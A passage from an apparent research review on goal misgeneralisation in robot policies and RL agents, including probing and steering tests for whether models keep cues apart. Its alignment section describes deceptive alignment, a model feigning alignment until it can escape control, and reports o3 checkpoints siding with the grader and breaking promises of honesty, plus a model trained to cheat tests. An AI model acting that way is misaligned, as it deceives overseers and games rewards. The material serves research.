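with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. For example, let positive numbers point to the moved object and negative ones to its old place. Suppose *v* is −0.5, which becomes −0.7 without grounding and 0.1 without the direct route. Then *v*_g is 0.2, *v*_d is −0.6, and the corrected value is −0.5 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the arm turns towards the object. (For this version, the researchers cut only the part of the grounding pathway that carries object names into the main camera's image.)

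The example also shows why strengthening the whole instruction can backfire. If the two contributions add, the whole instruction contributes 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and doubling it moves the arm further towards the old place. Counterfactual action guidance, an existing method that strengthens the whole instruction, cut π0.5's reaches to a moved can of soup from 21 out of 50 to 5.

On the LIBERO tasks with swapped objects, pathway-separated guidance raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Average success over three sets of tasks rose from 31.7% to 44.7%, close to the 46.1% achieved by a method that requires further training. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. But the researchers chose *a* and *b* on tasks that included moved objects, and some of the starting positions also appear in the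 evaluation, so this method too relied on conflict inputs for tuning.

Guidance can only amplify a distinction the policy already makes. For barbecue sauce, attention from the name barely favored the right object, and neither part of the correction helped. For objects moved more than 30 cm, guidance raised the reaching rate from 24% to 50%, whereas pushing the arm directly toward the target raised it to 81%. The policy's own signal usually points the right way but is often too weak or inaccurate over long distances.

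### Does protecting the backbone help?

If robot training damages what the vision-language model learned, one remedy is to change the model less. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) wrote the robot's movements as ordinary text, such as moving forward by a number of centimetres, so that the new data resembled what the model already knew. This let them train with low-rank updates alone, and their policy kept over 85% of the original model's performance on questions about images.

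OpenVLA, by contrast, scored zero on ten of twelve such tests. These zeros don't show total forgetting, because on one multiple-choice test it scored 0 on the English version but 43 on the Chinese version. At least part of the loss must therefore be in how the model answers. Low scores on general tests can also mislead in the case of π0.5, which did badly on most of them although it is the policy in which object names still led to the right part of the image.

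Hancock and colleagues also trained a version in which rarely used tokens stood for the digits of each movement. It answered questions about images about as well as the first version, so the low-rank updates had protected its knowledge. But when the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, it succeeded in 30% of trials, compared with 60% when movements were written as text. The estimates are rough, with 30 trials each, but preserving knowledge apparently doesn't ensure that the policy acts on it. Writing movements as text also made the robot slow, with a median of 6.1 seconds to produce each set of actions, and left it unable to rotate its gripper.

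Freezing the backbone is the most complete protection, and it usually costs more than it gains.

- *When to Switch* (2026) compares a frozen backbone with one trained alongside the action expert. Average success was 33.0% with the frozen backbone and 38.9% with joint training. On the tests of instructions, where a preserved language model ought to help most, it was 21.0% and 31.0%.
- *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports that freezing only the vision encoder lowered scores on the Simpler benchmark by 21 to 42 points in three models.
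- *MAPS* (2025) finds the reverse for vision, where freezing generally helped, but freezing the language layers reduced performance on a similar benchmark almost to zero.

*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) argues that frozen features support only limited control of a robot, so a good starting point is one that further training can adapt. These benchmarks mostly don't separate how well a model moves from which goal it chooses, so a frozen model may do worse simply because it moves badly. But the frozen versions of SmolVLA that followed the background moved well enough to succeed in at least 90% of familiar episodes, and they still chose the wrong goal whenever the cues conflicted.

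A compromise is to let the backbone change but penalise shifts in its activations from their pretrained values. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), this method gave higher success rates on altered LIBERO tasks than lower-rank updates, a lower learning rate, weight decay or averaging with the original weights. It beat the best alternative by 5.7 points on one benchmark and 1.7 on another.

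Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the action expert, which usually starts from random weights. Their method, APT, first trains the action expert to predict movements from images without any instruction, then adds language. On simulated pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, ordinary joint training succeeded in 56% of episodes. Preventing the action expert from changing the backbone gave 58%, while pretraining the action expert and then training everything gave 84%. So protecting the backbone was neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of generalisation.

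Under Zhang and colleagues' bound, language can still reduce the second-stage loss by at most *ε*, so pretraining the action expert doesn't strengthen the incentive to use instructions. In their LIBERO tests, APT did slightly better than π0.5 when instructions were changed (30.9% success against 29.6%) and clearly worse when objects were moved (18.8% against 31.7%).

### Changing what the demonstrations require

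The more direct remedy is to add data in which the cues disagree. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbot*, describe the problem as redundancy. If a shortcut *s* already predicts a decision *d*, the relevant evidence *e* adds only

*I*(*d*; *e* | *s*) = *I*(*d*; *e*) − *R*

where *R* is the information that the shortcut duplicates. More demonstrations of the same kind leave *R* as it was. In their experiments with a real robot, doubling the number of demonstrations raised π0.5's success only from 42% to 48%, and it still went for a distracting object near its wrist camera in 66% of trials designed to tempt it.

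They then made three changes to the data. They inserted distracting objects into the wrist camera's images without changing the correct movement, wrote more specific descriptions of each step, and added relabelled pieces of failed and random movements. Together, these changes raised success to 84% and cut the rate at which the robot went for the distractor to 20%. Removing the wrist camera lowered that rate further, to 12%, but the robot picked the requested object in only 48% of trials.

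To detect such false improvements, Liu and colleagues propose a score that combines *S*, the share of a required change in movement that the policy makes, with *R*_c, how much it moves in response to an irrelevant change:

GF = 2*S*(1 − *R*_c) / (*S* + 1 − *R*_c)

A policy that ignores an input has *R*_c = 0 but also *S* = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well they avoided shortcuts, compared with 0.31 for task success.

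Chen and colleagues tried to weaken the link between instruction and place by adding demonstrations with the same instruction but a different layout, so that the correct movement depended on the scene. On a real robot, with 400 demonstrations in each case, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40. The layouts have to look different, though. When they mirrored some simulated scenes front to back, the correct movement changed but the objects stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

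### Which claim fails in which policy?

PaliGemma can find an object by name after it moves, so the web data is probably not the weak point in the four-claim argument for objects and their positions. The policies differ in what happens next.

| Policy | What the tests found | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Links most names to moved objects, but the direct route from the instruction usually outweighs this | Behaviour depends on the distinction |
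| π0 and π0-FAST | Start from PaliGemma but lose the link during robot pretraining | Later training preserves the distinction |
| SmolVLA | Has a backbone that is normally frozen, and attention that hardly varies with the name | Probably separate representation |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Attention hardly varies with the name, and the arm follows the scene | Separate representation or its preservation |
| GR00T N1.7 | Keeps the requested object's identity, but usually goes to the original target | Behaviour depends on the distinction, at least for the object's identity |
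| TurboVLA | Follows the scene, but its attention is unmeasured | Unknown |

The entries for SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT rest on attention alone, and other tests might find a link that attention doesn't show. The answer can also change with the pair of cues. In simulation, SmolVLA resisted the viewpoint and the background but followed the layout of the scene. π0 fails to preserve the link between an object's name and its position. With task scrubbing, though, it followed the instruction over the viewpoint in about half of the crossed episodes, so it still distinguished those two cues. Even π0.5 fails in two ways. It can usually find the soup but goes elsewhere, and it can't reliably find the barbecue sauce.

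## How do agents trained from scratch differ, and what follows for alignment?

Robot policies built on pretrained models often follow the wrong cue, but agents without pretraining might do worse. In the two-cue linear example, training from small initial weights left the vectors for the cues only 2° apart. If real agents behaved like that, an agent trained only on CoinRun would barely distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

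### A coin feature without pretraining

In 2020, interpretability researchers examined a CoinRun agent that seems to contradict this prediction. They trained the agent, a small convolutional network, for about 2 billion time steps on levels that always had the coin at the end. The network chose an action for each screen and estimated its chance of completing the level.

To find out what this estimate depended on, the researchers used attribution, which measures how much each hidden activation raises or lowers an output. They reduced the attributions to a few directions and looked at the screens that activated each direction most. In the third of the five convolutional layers, the directions matched objects in the game, such as buzzsaws, enemies and coins. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it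 were a coin.

Some of these directions clearly affected behaviour. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw from 0.4% to 12.8%, while failures from enemies hardly changed. The agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent, since the original agent failed 32.2% of levels this way when buzzsaws were invisible. The researchers didn't remove the coin direction, so the evidence that it works independently is weaker.

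That direction responded to coins but also to a speed indicator in the top left corner of the screen, which turns white when the agent runs right at full speed. The response to the indicator rarely matters in training, because coins never appear in the left half of the screen.

Attribution also can't determine how much the coin and the wall each contribute to the network's estimate. The researchers give the example of a network whose estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. One such network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The two would give the same estimates in training but different ones for a coin on its own.

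The network probably learned a coin feature because convolutional layers process small patches of the screen. A unit in the third layer responds to about 24 by 24 pixels of a 64 by 64 screen, so its patch can include the coin without much of the wall. Shorter walls also occur elsewhere in the levels. The two cues therefore always appear together in a whole level but not in a small patch, which may be enough to separate them in early layers.

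Information about the coin may not reach the agent's later layers. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on the usual levels, then moved the coin and let the agent hand control to a more capable agent when it seemed unsure. It mostly asked for help after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin on the way. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain about its next action.

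Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper policies on levels with displaced coins to decide when the agent should get help. One received the screen as input and triggered help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. It triggered help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

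That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Many of the displaced coins were on ledges, so the second helper could do very well without looking for the coin, and may have ignored a weak signal of the coin in the network. A linear probe would be a more direct test. The two studies used different networks and slightly different versions of the game, but their results are compatible if early layers detect the coin and later layers discard that information.

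### What varied levels do and don't provide

The researchers who found the coin direction suspected that it depended on the variety of the levels. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network usually develops features people can interpret, such as object detectors, if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but draws them from a small set of pictures, and the researchers found interpretable features only in the layer that detects objects.

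They tested the hypothesis by training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two of the researchers then judged whether eight features from each agent consistently picked out the same objects and affected the estimate of success in a sensible way. The table shows averages over the agents and the judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
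|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one took, and its features detected irrelevant objects in the background.

The judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear, which could exaggerate it. The researchers call the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

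Even if the hypothesis is right, varied layouts don't determine the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained their agents on 100,000 levels, and the agents still ran past coins placed elsewhere in the level. The training levels varied in almost every other way, but the coin was always at the end, so reaching the coin always meant reaching the end.

Agents without pretraining can learn the intended goal when the levels vary the relation between that goal and its proxy. Shah and colleagues placed coins at random in the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tracks an agent learning to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then learned the proxy,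 heading for the corner and passing through the cheese if it could. The episodes with cheese elsewhere corrected this, and the agent finally went straight for the cheese.

### What maze agents carry over from one goal to the next

Colour and shape share the same pixels, so they are harder to separate than a coin and a wall, which are in different places. Brown and Young (2026) studied colour and shape in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained twelve agents from random weights to find an object in a maze, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. The agent that learned to find a red cross never saw a red object of another shape or a cross of another colour.

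Brown and Young then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 two-stage agents and brought the total to 108. In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and they recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

The agents' preferences were consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The preferences were also largely additive. In a larger set of 298 agents, scoring each object by adding the agent's value for its colour to the agent's value for its shape achieved 88% of the improvement over random guessing that came from scoring every object separately.

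This is behavioural evidence that agents trained from scratch needn't merge cues that always co-occur. Colour is easy to keep separate from other cues, though, because an image already stores red, green and blue as separate numbers.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, while black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds, and the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. It seems safer to conclude that networks follow the more salient cue than that they prefer shape.

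Brown and Young capture these effects in a simple model. An object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and training on a goal *g* raises the value of *g* to a fixed target. The value of each feature *f*, such as red or cross-shaped, changes by

change in *f* = (target − current value of *g*) × *K*(*f*, *g*) / *K*(*g*, *g*)

Here *K* measures similarity, estimated from the agents' choices. *K*(*f*, *g*) is the similarity of *f* to the goal's colour plus its similarity to the goal's shape, and *K*(*g*, *g*) is the sum of *K*(*f*, *g*) over the goal's two features. The formula assumes that training runs until it reaches the target and that the maze contains no other object.

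The similarity of a feature to itself acts as its learning rate. It is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. This is close to the rule for a linear classifier on frozen activations, where each cue's influence depends on the square of how far it moves them. With a target of 1 and all values starting at zero, the fitted similarities give these results:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
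|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

In the third row, the agent already values red when it starts learning to find a red cross, so the red cross starts at a value of 0.42 and training has to add only 0.58. Some of that goes to red, so the value of the cross shape ends at 0.25 instead of 0.67. Psychologists call the same effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later added to the light.

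The real agents behaved the same way. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Values from the first stage also persisted when the two goals shared neither color nor shape. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

Order mattered mainly when the goals shared a feature. Across all the agents, a version of the model that ignored order predicted choices almost as well as the full one (average error of 0.153 versus 0.151). A version that used only the final stage did worse (0.204), though still better than random guessing (0.368).

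These two-stage agents are a small model of pretraining followed by fine-tuning. The network enters the second stage with existing features and preferences, and the second-stage data never separate the goal's colour from its shape. Which cue the agent follows therefore depends partly on what it learned in the first stage. Blocking protects the intended goal if that earlier learning favours the intended cue. But if it favours the proxy, the agent can already earn most of the reward by following the proxy and has little reason to learn anything else.

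The analogy to pretraining is limited because the first stage in these experiments was as narrow as the second and rewarded agents for reaching an object. Pretraining on web data is much broader, and a model can learn from it what a coin is without ever being rewarded for reaching one. The results may therefore apply more directly to successive stages of reinforcement learning. Brown and Young also used one type of network and trained each agent only once.

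### The missing comparison

A direct test would train pretrained and randomly initialised agents on the same co-occurring cues, then test them with the cues separated. No published experiment seems to have done this. In the closest robot experiment, Gerigk and colleagues found more shortcuts when the part of SmolVLA that controls movement had no robot pretraining, but both versions had a pretrained vision-language model.

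Several studies compare pretrained image encoders with encoders trained from scratch, but they measure how well agents perform rather than which cue the agents follow, and their results are mixed.

- *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests agents that learn to predict their environment. In unfamiliar settings, most pretrained encoders did no better than encoders trained from scratch, and in one set of tasks they did worse.
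- Williams and Polydoros (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the better choice depended on the task, although pretrained encoders trained faster and needed to store less past experience.
- *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) reports that agents with encoders trained on labelled photographs tended to overlook opponents or targets in some Atari games. The suggested reason is that these encoders had learned to classify single objects, whereas the games show several at once.
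- *DMC-VB* (2024) pretrains encoders on mazes with varied hidden goals. This improved later learning of a single fixed goal from a few demonstrations.

The last result is encouraging because the pretraining was varied and the later task was narrow. But with a fixed start and a fixed goal, we can't tell from the agent's success whether it learned the goal or just the route.

CoinRun would suit the missing experiment well. Researchers could train many copies of the same network on levels with the coin at the end. Some copies would start from random weights, some from pretraining on ordinary images, and a third group from pretraining on similar images edited so that coins appear only beside end walls. The third group would control for pretraining's other effects, such as faster learning and better features unrelated to coins. If agents pretrained on ordinary images went for displaced coins more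 often than the third group, the likely reason would be that their pretraining data had separated the cues.

All three groups would need to perform equally well on the training levels. The researchers would then move the coin and compare how often agents picked it up with how often they passed through the same spot when it was invisible. They would also probe every layer before and after training on the game, using screens that show only one of the cues. Finally, they could add a few displaced coins to the training levels and count how many each group needed before it pursued the coin.

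Earlier results suggest that pretrained agents would represent the coin better, but they might still run past it because the wall fills more of the screen. Their clearest advantage would probably be that they needed fewer displaced coins. Similarly, in the bird experiments by Tamkin and colleagues, choosing which images to label saved effort only when the classifiers were pretrained.

### Does it help to understand the goal first?

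The same question arises for AI systems meant to follow instructions and behave ethically. One worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal other than the one its developers intended, understands that it is in training, and behaves as they want until it can escape their control.

Some alignment researchers argue that a pretrained model is unlikely to learn a proxy instead of the goal its developers intend. A model trained from scratch might start to pursue a proxy before it understands what its developers want. But a language model already has concepts of following instructions and of ethics before fine-tuning turns it into an agent. Fine-tuning then only has to connect the model's behaviour to those concepts, which should be easier than building a separate proxy. Developers can also state the goal in the prompt. One proponent estimates that transformative AI has a less than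 1% chance of being deceptively aligned by default.

This argument doesn't require the model to understand ethics perfectly. Suppose it tries to follow ethical norms but has a slightly wrong idea of them. It can't deliberately hide the error, because it isn't aware of it. When the error lowers its reward, training should correct it. By contrast, a model that already pursues an unrelated goal can use its understanding of ethics to appear aligned.

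The first step of the argument is well supported. PaliGemma can find a named object after it moves, and language models know a great deal about instructions and norms. The maze agent headed for the corner before it learned to go for the cheese, which fits the claim that agents trained from scratch can pursue a proxy first.

The second step depends on conflict inputs, which are examples on which a model openly pursuing the proxy would behave differently from an aligned one. Proponents assume that training includes them. Without them, the gradient does not push the model towards the intended concept over the proxy, however well the model understands that concept. For example, some of the letter-counting models of Jain and colleagues had mastered the intended count in pretraining but still got most conflict strings wrong after fine-tuning.

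Proponents reply that perfect proxies are artificial, because researchers build them into toy experiments on purpose and a broad training set is unlikely to contain one. This is reasonable for the coin and the wall, since a developer who trained an agent on thousands of different games would probably separate the two by accident. But even agents without pretraining learn the intended goal when inputs where the goal and the proxy conflict are common enough. Understanding the goal first should therefore matter most when such inputs exist but are rare.

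The argument is also weaker where pretraining data are scarce, and its proponents mention robotics as a possible exception. Robot policies can interpret an instruction correctly and still not act on it. For example, π0.5 can usually locate a moved object by name but tends to reach for where the object used to be.

### Pretraining supplies the proxy too

A model pretrained on web text learns what people want, but also what they approve of, how they make mistakes, and how developers train AI systems. One critic of the optimistic argument points out that human raters sometimes reward false or harmful answers, and that some of these errors are predictable. A model that understands the raters could learn to seek high ratings instead of doing what the developers intended. Proponents treat this as a separate problem from deceptive alignment, since the model would be pursuing reward itself. But it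 is directly relevant to which cue a model follows, high ratings or the developers' intent.

*Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception*, an online essay, takes the objection further. It considers a pretrained model that already has an objective when developers fine-tune it to win human approval. Replacing that objective may take about as much training as learning the new one from scratch. But the model already understands approval, so it could earn the reward sooner by seeking approval as a means to its old objective.

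This argument depends on the pretrained model having an objective. A commenter on the essay objects that a language model is better described as a bundle of heuristics for predicting text, and suggests that the argument might apply when both stages are reinforcement learning. Both stages were reinforcement learning for Brown and Young's agents, and their first-stage values persisted. However, the agents pursued those values openly in the tests, and nothing suggests that they hid them during training.

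The two sides agree that pretraining supplies useful concepts, but those concepts don't determine which one fine-tuning will reinforce. Anguita and colleagues theorise that fine-tuning favours whichever cue pretraining relied on, whether or not it is the intended one. Fine-tuning could similarly favour human approval over what people actually want if approval is more prominent in the model's activations or easier to predict from the text of a task.

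### Reinforcement learning across many environments

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task after pretraining, so neither a CoinRun agent nor a narrowly fine-tuned classifier closely resembles these models. Variety across tasks should separate many cues that co-occur by accident, but it is less effective at separating the intended goal from the judgement of the grader, the automated process that assigns the reward.

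Doing the task well and satisfying the grader call for different behaviour only when the grader is wrong, and in those cases the reward favours satisfying the grader. Training on those inputs therefore reinforces satisfying the grader rather than doing the task well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes the corresponding assumption explicit: its method needs levels that distinguish the two goals, and a reliable reward for the intended goal in those levels.

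Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models learn to follow the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each on invented documents implying that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. A model that follows only its developers' wishes should become more honest after training on the first set of documents, and a model that follows the grader should become more honest after training on the second.

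In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion (%) | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version clearly distinguished the grader's preferences from the developers' and sided with the grader. Having separate concepts did not prevent this behaviour and may have made it possible. Across 14 coding evaluations, models also sided with the grader more on average as training went on, though the trend varied between evaluations. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

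The effect may depend on the model or its training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. So reinforcement learning on top of pretraining doesn't always produce a noticeable preference for the grader, and the difference between Olmo 3 and the earlier model is still unexplained.

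Adding more environments might even make the problem worse. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit specific to one game earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every game. In the toy model, with enough variety, reward-seeking takes over even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which researchers can use to test such arguments on real models.

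A model's tendencies before reinforcement learning can also decide which of two equally rewarded strategies wins. Suppose a model pursues the intended goal 20% of the time, the proxy 10% of the time, and does something useless otherwise. Both goals earn a reward of 1. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with one adjustable score per strategy, each score rises at a rate proportional to

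probability of the strategy × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.3, so the rates are 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the intended goal and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the proxy. The more common strategy grows faster and extends its lead. By the time the model earns the reward 99% of the time, it pursues the intended goal about 14 times as often as the proxy, up from twice as often at the start. If the starting probabilities were swapped, the proxy would lead by the same margin.

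Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". Geodesic studies the alignment of models just before heavy reinforcement learning, including what they inherit from pretraining. In the example, both goals are available to the model from the start, and the outcome depends on how often the model already acts on each, even if it understands both equally well.

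## How can a retained distinction be tested and used?

Developers who suspect that two cues always match in their training data need a test that goes beyond those data. The test below combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately.

### A test in six steps

Suppose developers have fine-tuned a pretrained model on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end and saved copies of it (checkpoints) along the way.

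1. Collect inputs from outside the task in which the cues vary independently. Here that means equal numbers of screens with the coin alone, the end wall alone, both and neither.
2. Find a direction for each cue in the pretrained model. The simplest method subtracts the average activations for screens without the coin from the average for screens with it, so that the wall's contribution cancels.
3. Check that each probe responds only to its own cue. A coin probe fitted on screens without the wall should also work on screens with it.
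4. Apply the same probes to the fine-tuned checkpoints, and fit new ones as well. If the old probes still work, the distinction has stayed where it was. If only the new ones work, fine-tuning has moved the distinction or the model has learned it afresh. If neither kind works, a linear probe can't read the distinction at that layer.
5. Shift the activations along one cue's direction and watch the behaviour, then do the same for the other cue.
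6. Repeat the shifts with random directions of the same length. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.03 with any given direction, so it should do little. If it changes behaviour as much as the coin direction does, the shift is probably just disrupting the network.

Probes need controls too. Barez and colleagues give the example of a part-of-speech probe that works by detecting how common a word is. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check in which researchers give each word a random label and train a probe to predict it. A probe that succeeds at this can memorise words, so its success with real labels is weak evidence that the network represents the labelled property. An untrained network, which Hermann and Lampinen used, is another useful baseline.

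Random directions are a fairly lenient control for step 6. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also compares its edits with no edit and with shifts towards the wrong target. For the coin, a wrong target could be an enemy or a buzzsaw.

Anthropic used linear probes to follow a distinction through the training of a much larger model, Claude Fable 5, as Højmark and colleagues recount. The probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in, and that this difference grew during training. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

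### When the two directions overlap

Shifting one cue is harder to interpret when the cues' directions aren't orthogonal. Suppose both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.8, with *u* = (1, 0) for the coin and *v* = (0.8, 0.6) for the wall. If we read each cue by projecting the activations onto its direction, a shift of 1 along the coin direction also raises the wall reading by 0.8. The part of the wall direction that is unique to the wall is

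*v* − 0.8*u* = (0, 0.6)

which has length 0.6. Raising the wall reading by 1 without changing the coin reading therefore takes a shift of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, along this part.

A probe fitted on balanced screens corrects for the overlap. The coin probe becomes (*u* − 0.8*v*)/0.36, which gives 1 for the coin and 0 for the wall. But its weights have length 1.67, so it is 1.67 times as sensitive to random noise as a simple projection. With a cosine of 0.99, it would be about seven times as sensitive, and a distinction that exists in principle could be very hard to measure.

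The later layers don't necessarily use the cues the way a probe does. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the agent's output depends only on *u* + *v*, the one direction present in its training data. A shift of 1 along either cue's direction then changes the output by 1.8, so the agent seems to respond to both cues. But a shift along the difference direction, *u* − *v*, doesn't change the output. Step 5 should therefore include a shift along *u* − *v* to test whether the agent prefers one cue to the other.

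### Cues that are readable but unused, and the reverse

A change in a probe's reading is a poor measure of change in the model's behaviour. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted features that only their truth probe used, the probe's reading shifted by 24%. Deleting features that both the probe and the model used shifted the reading by only 5% but flipped far more of the model's answers.

A network can also use information that a probe can barely decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could only weakly decode the count from the image tokens that showed objects, yet replacing those tokens' activations changed the answer. In the final layers, probes decoded the count accurately from the same kind of token, but replacing the activations had no effect, apparently because the network had already moved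 the information it needed into the token that produces its answer. Testing a single layer can therefore mislead in either direction, so experimenters should test several.

How strongly a network represents a cue is also an unreliable guide to how much the cue matters to the task. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated properties of a list of ones and zeros. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists, so both mattered equally to the task. But the easy property accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the two main directions of variation, a network still reported the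 easy property perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one.

Learning order explains part of this gap, since teaching the hard property first narrowed it but didn't close it. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, adds that a network can represent a nonlinear property in several ways that aren't equivalent, whereas the natural ways of representing a linear property are equivalent. The networks also represented common properties more strongly than rare ones of equal difficulty, so a coin that appears in few pretraining images could have a weak representation even in a model that recognises it reliably.

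Lampinen and colleagues also ran a version of step 5. They took the difference between a network's activations with and without a property, and added or subtracted multiples of it. A large enough shift flipped every answer about that property and left answers about the other property unchanged, except when they shifted the hard property by an extreme amount. This is close to an ideal result for two separate cues. The hard property needed a smaller shift because its two values were closer together. Comparing shifts of equal length would therefore make the hard property look more influential than the easy one, so it is fairer to measure each shift relative to the distance between that cue's two values.

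How strongly a cue is represented helps predict whether a new classifier will use it. In the earlier experiments on competing features, classifiers trained on the networks' activations relied mainly on the easy property when both properties predicted the label very well and to the same degree.

### Dictionaries that merge cues

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder and search its dictionary for directions that represent a coin and a wall, instead of choosing the cues in advance. But co-occurring cues cause an error called feature absorption in these dictionaries.

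Sparse autoencoder training penalizes each dictionary entry in proportion to how strongly it is active. Suppose two features that always co-occur have orthogonal directions of length 1. Using a separate entry for each gives a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry that points along their sum reproduces the activations equally well, with a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41.

The post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* demonstrates this with artificial data. One feature was active in 25% of examples, and a second was active in 5%, always together with the first. The dictionary learned an entry for the first feature, but that entry was inactive whenever the second feature was present. A different entry represented both, with a strength of 1.42. In a real dictionary for Google's Gemma models, an entry that seemed to detect words starting with "S" did not respond to "short". *A is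 for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the penalty whenever one feature implies another, without worsening the reconstruction.

The problem can also occur when co-occurrence is imperfect. In another of the post's experiments, the second feature occurred without the first 5% of the time. With a mild penalty, the first feature's entry still responded when both were present, but at only 0.61 of full strength. With a penalty four times as large, it again didn't respond. Making the autoencoder use the same weights to detect and reconstruct a feature solved the problem in the toy model, but the post doesn't test this on a language model. *SAEBench* (2025) offers a way to measure the problem in real dictionaries, by checking where the main entries for a word's first letter fail and other entries compensate.

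Coin and wall are an extreme case, because in the fine-tuning data each implies the other. A dictionary trained on those activations would need only one entry for both, even if the network represents them in orthogonal directions, so a merged entry would be no evidence that fine-tuning had merged the cues. The dictionary has to be trained on more varied data, and the labelled screens from step 1 can show whether its entries respond to the cues as their names suggest.

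### Edits that wake up silent units

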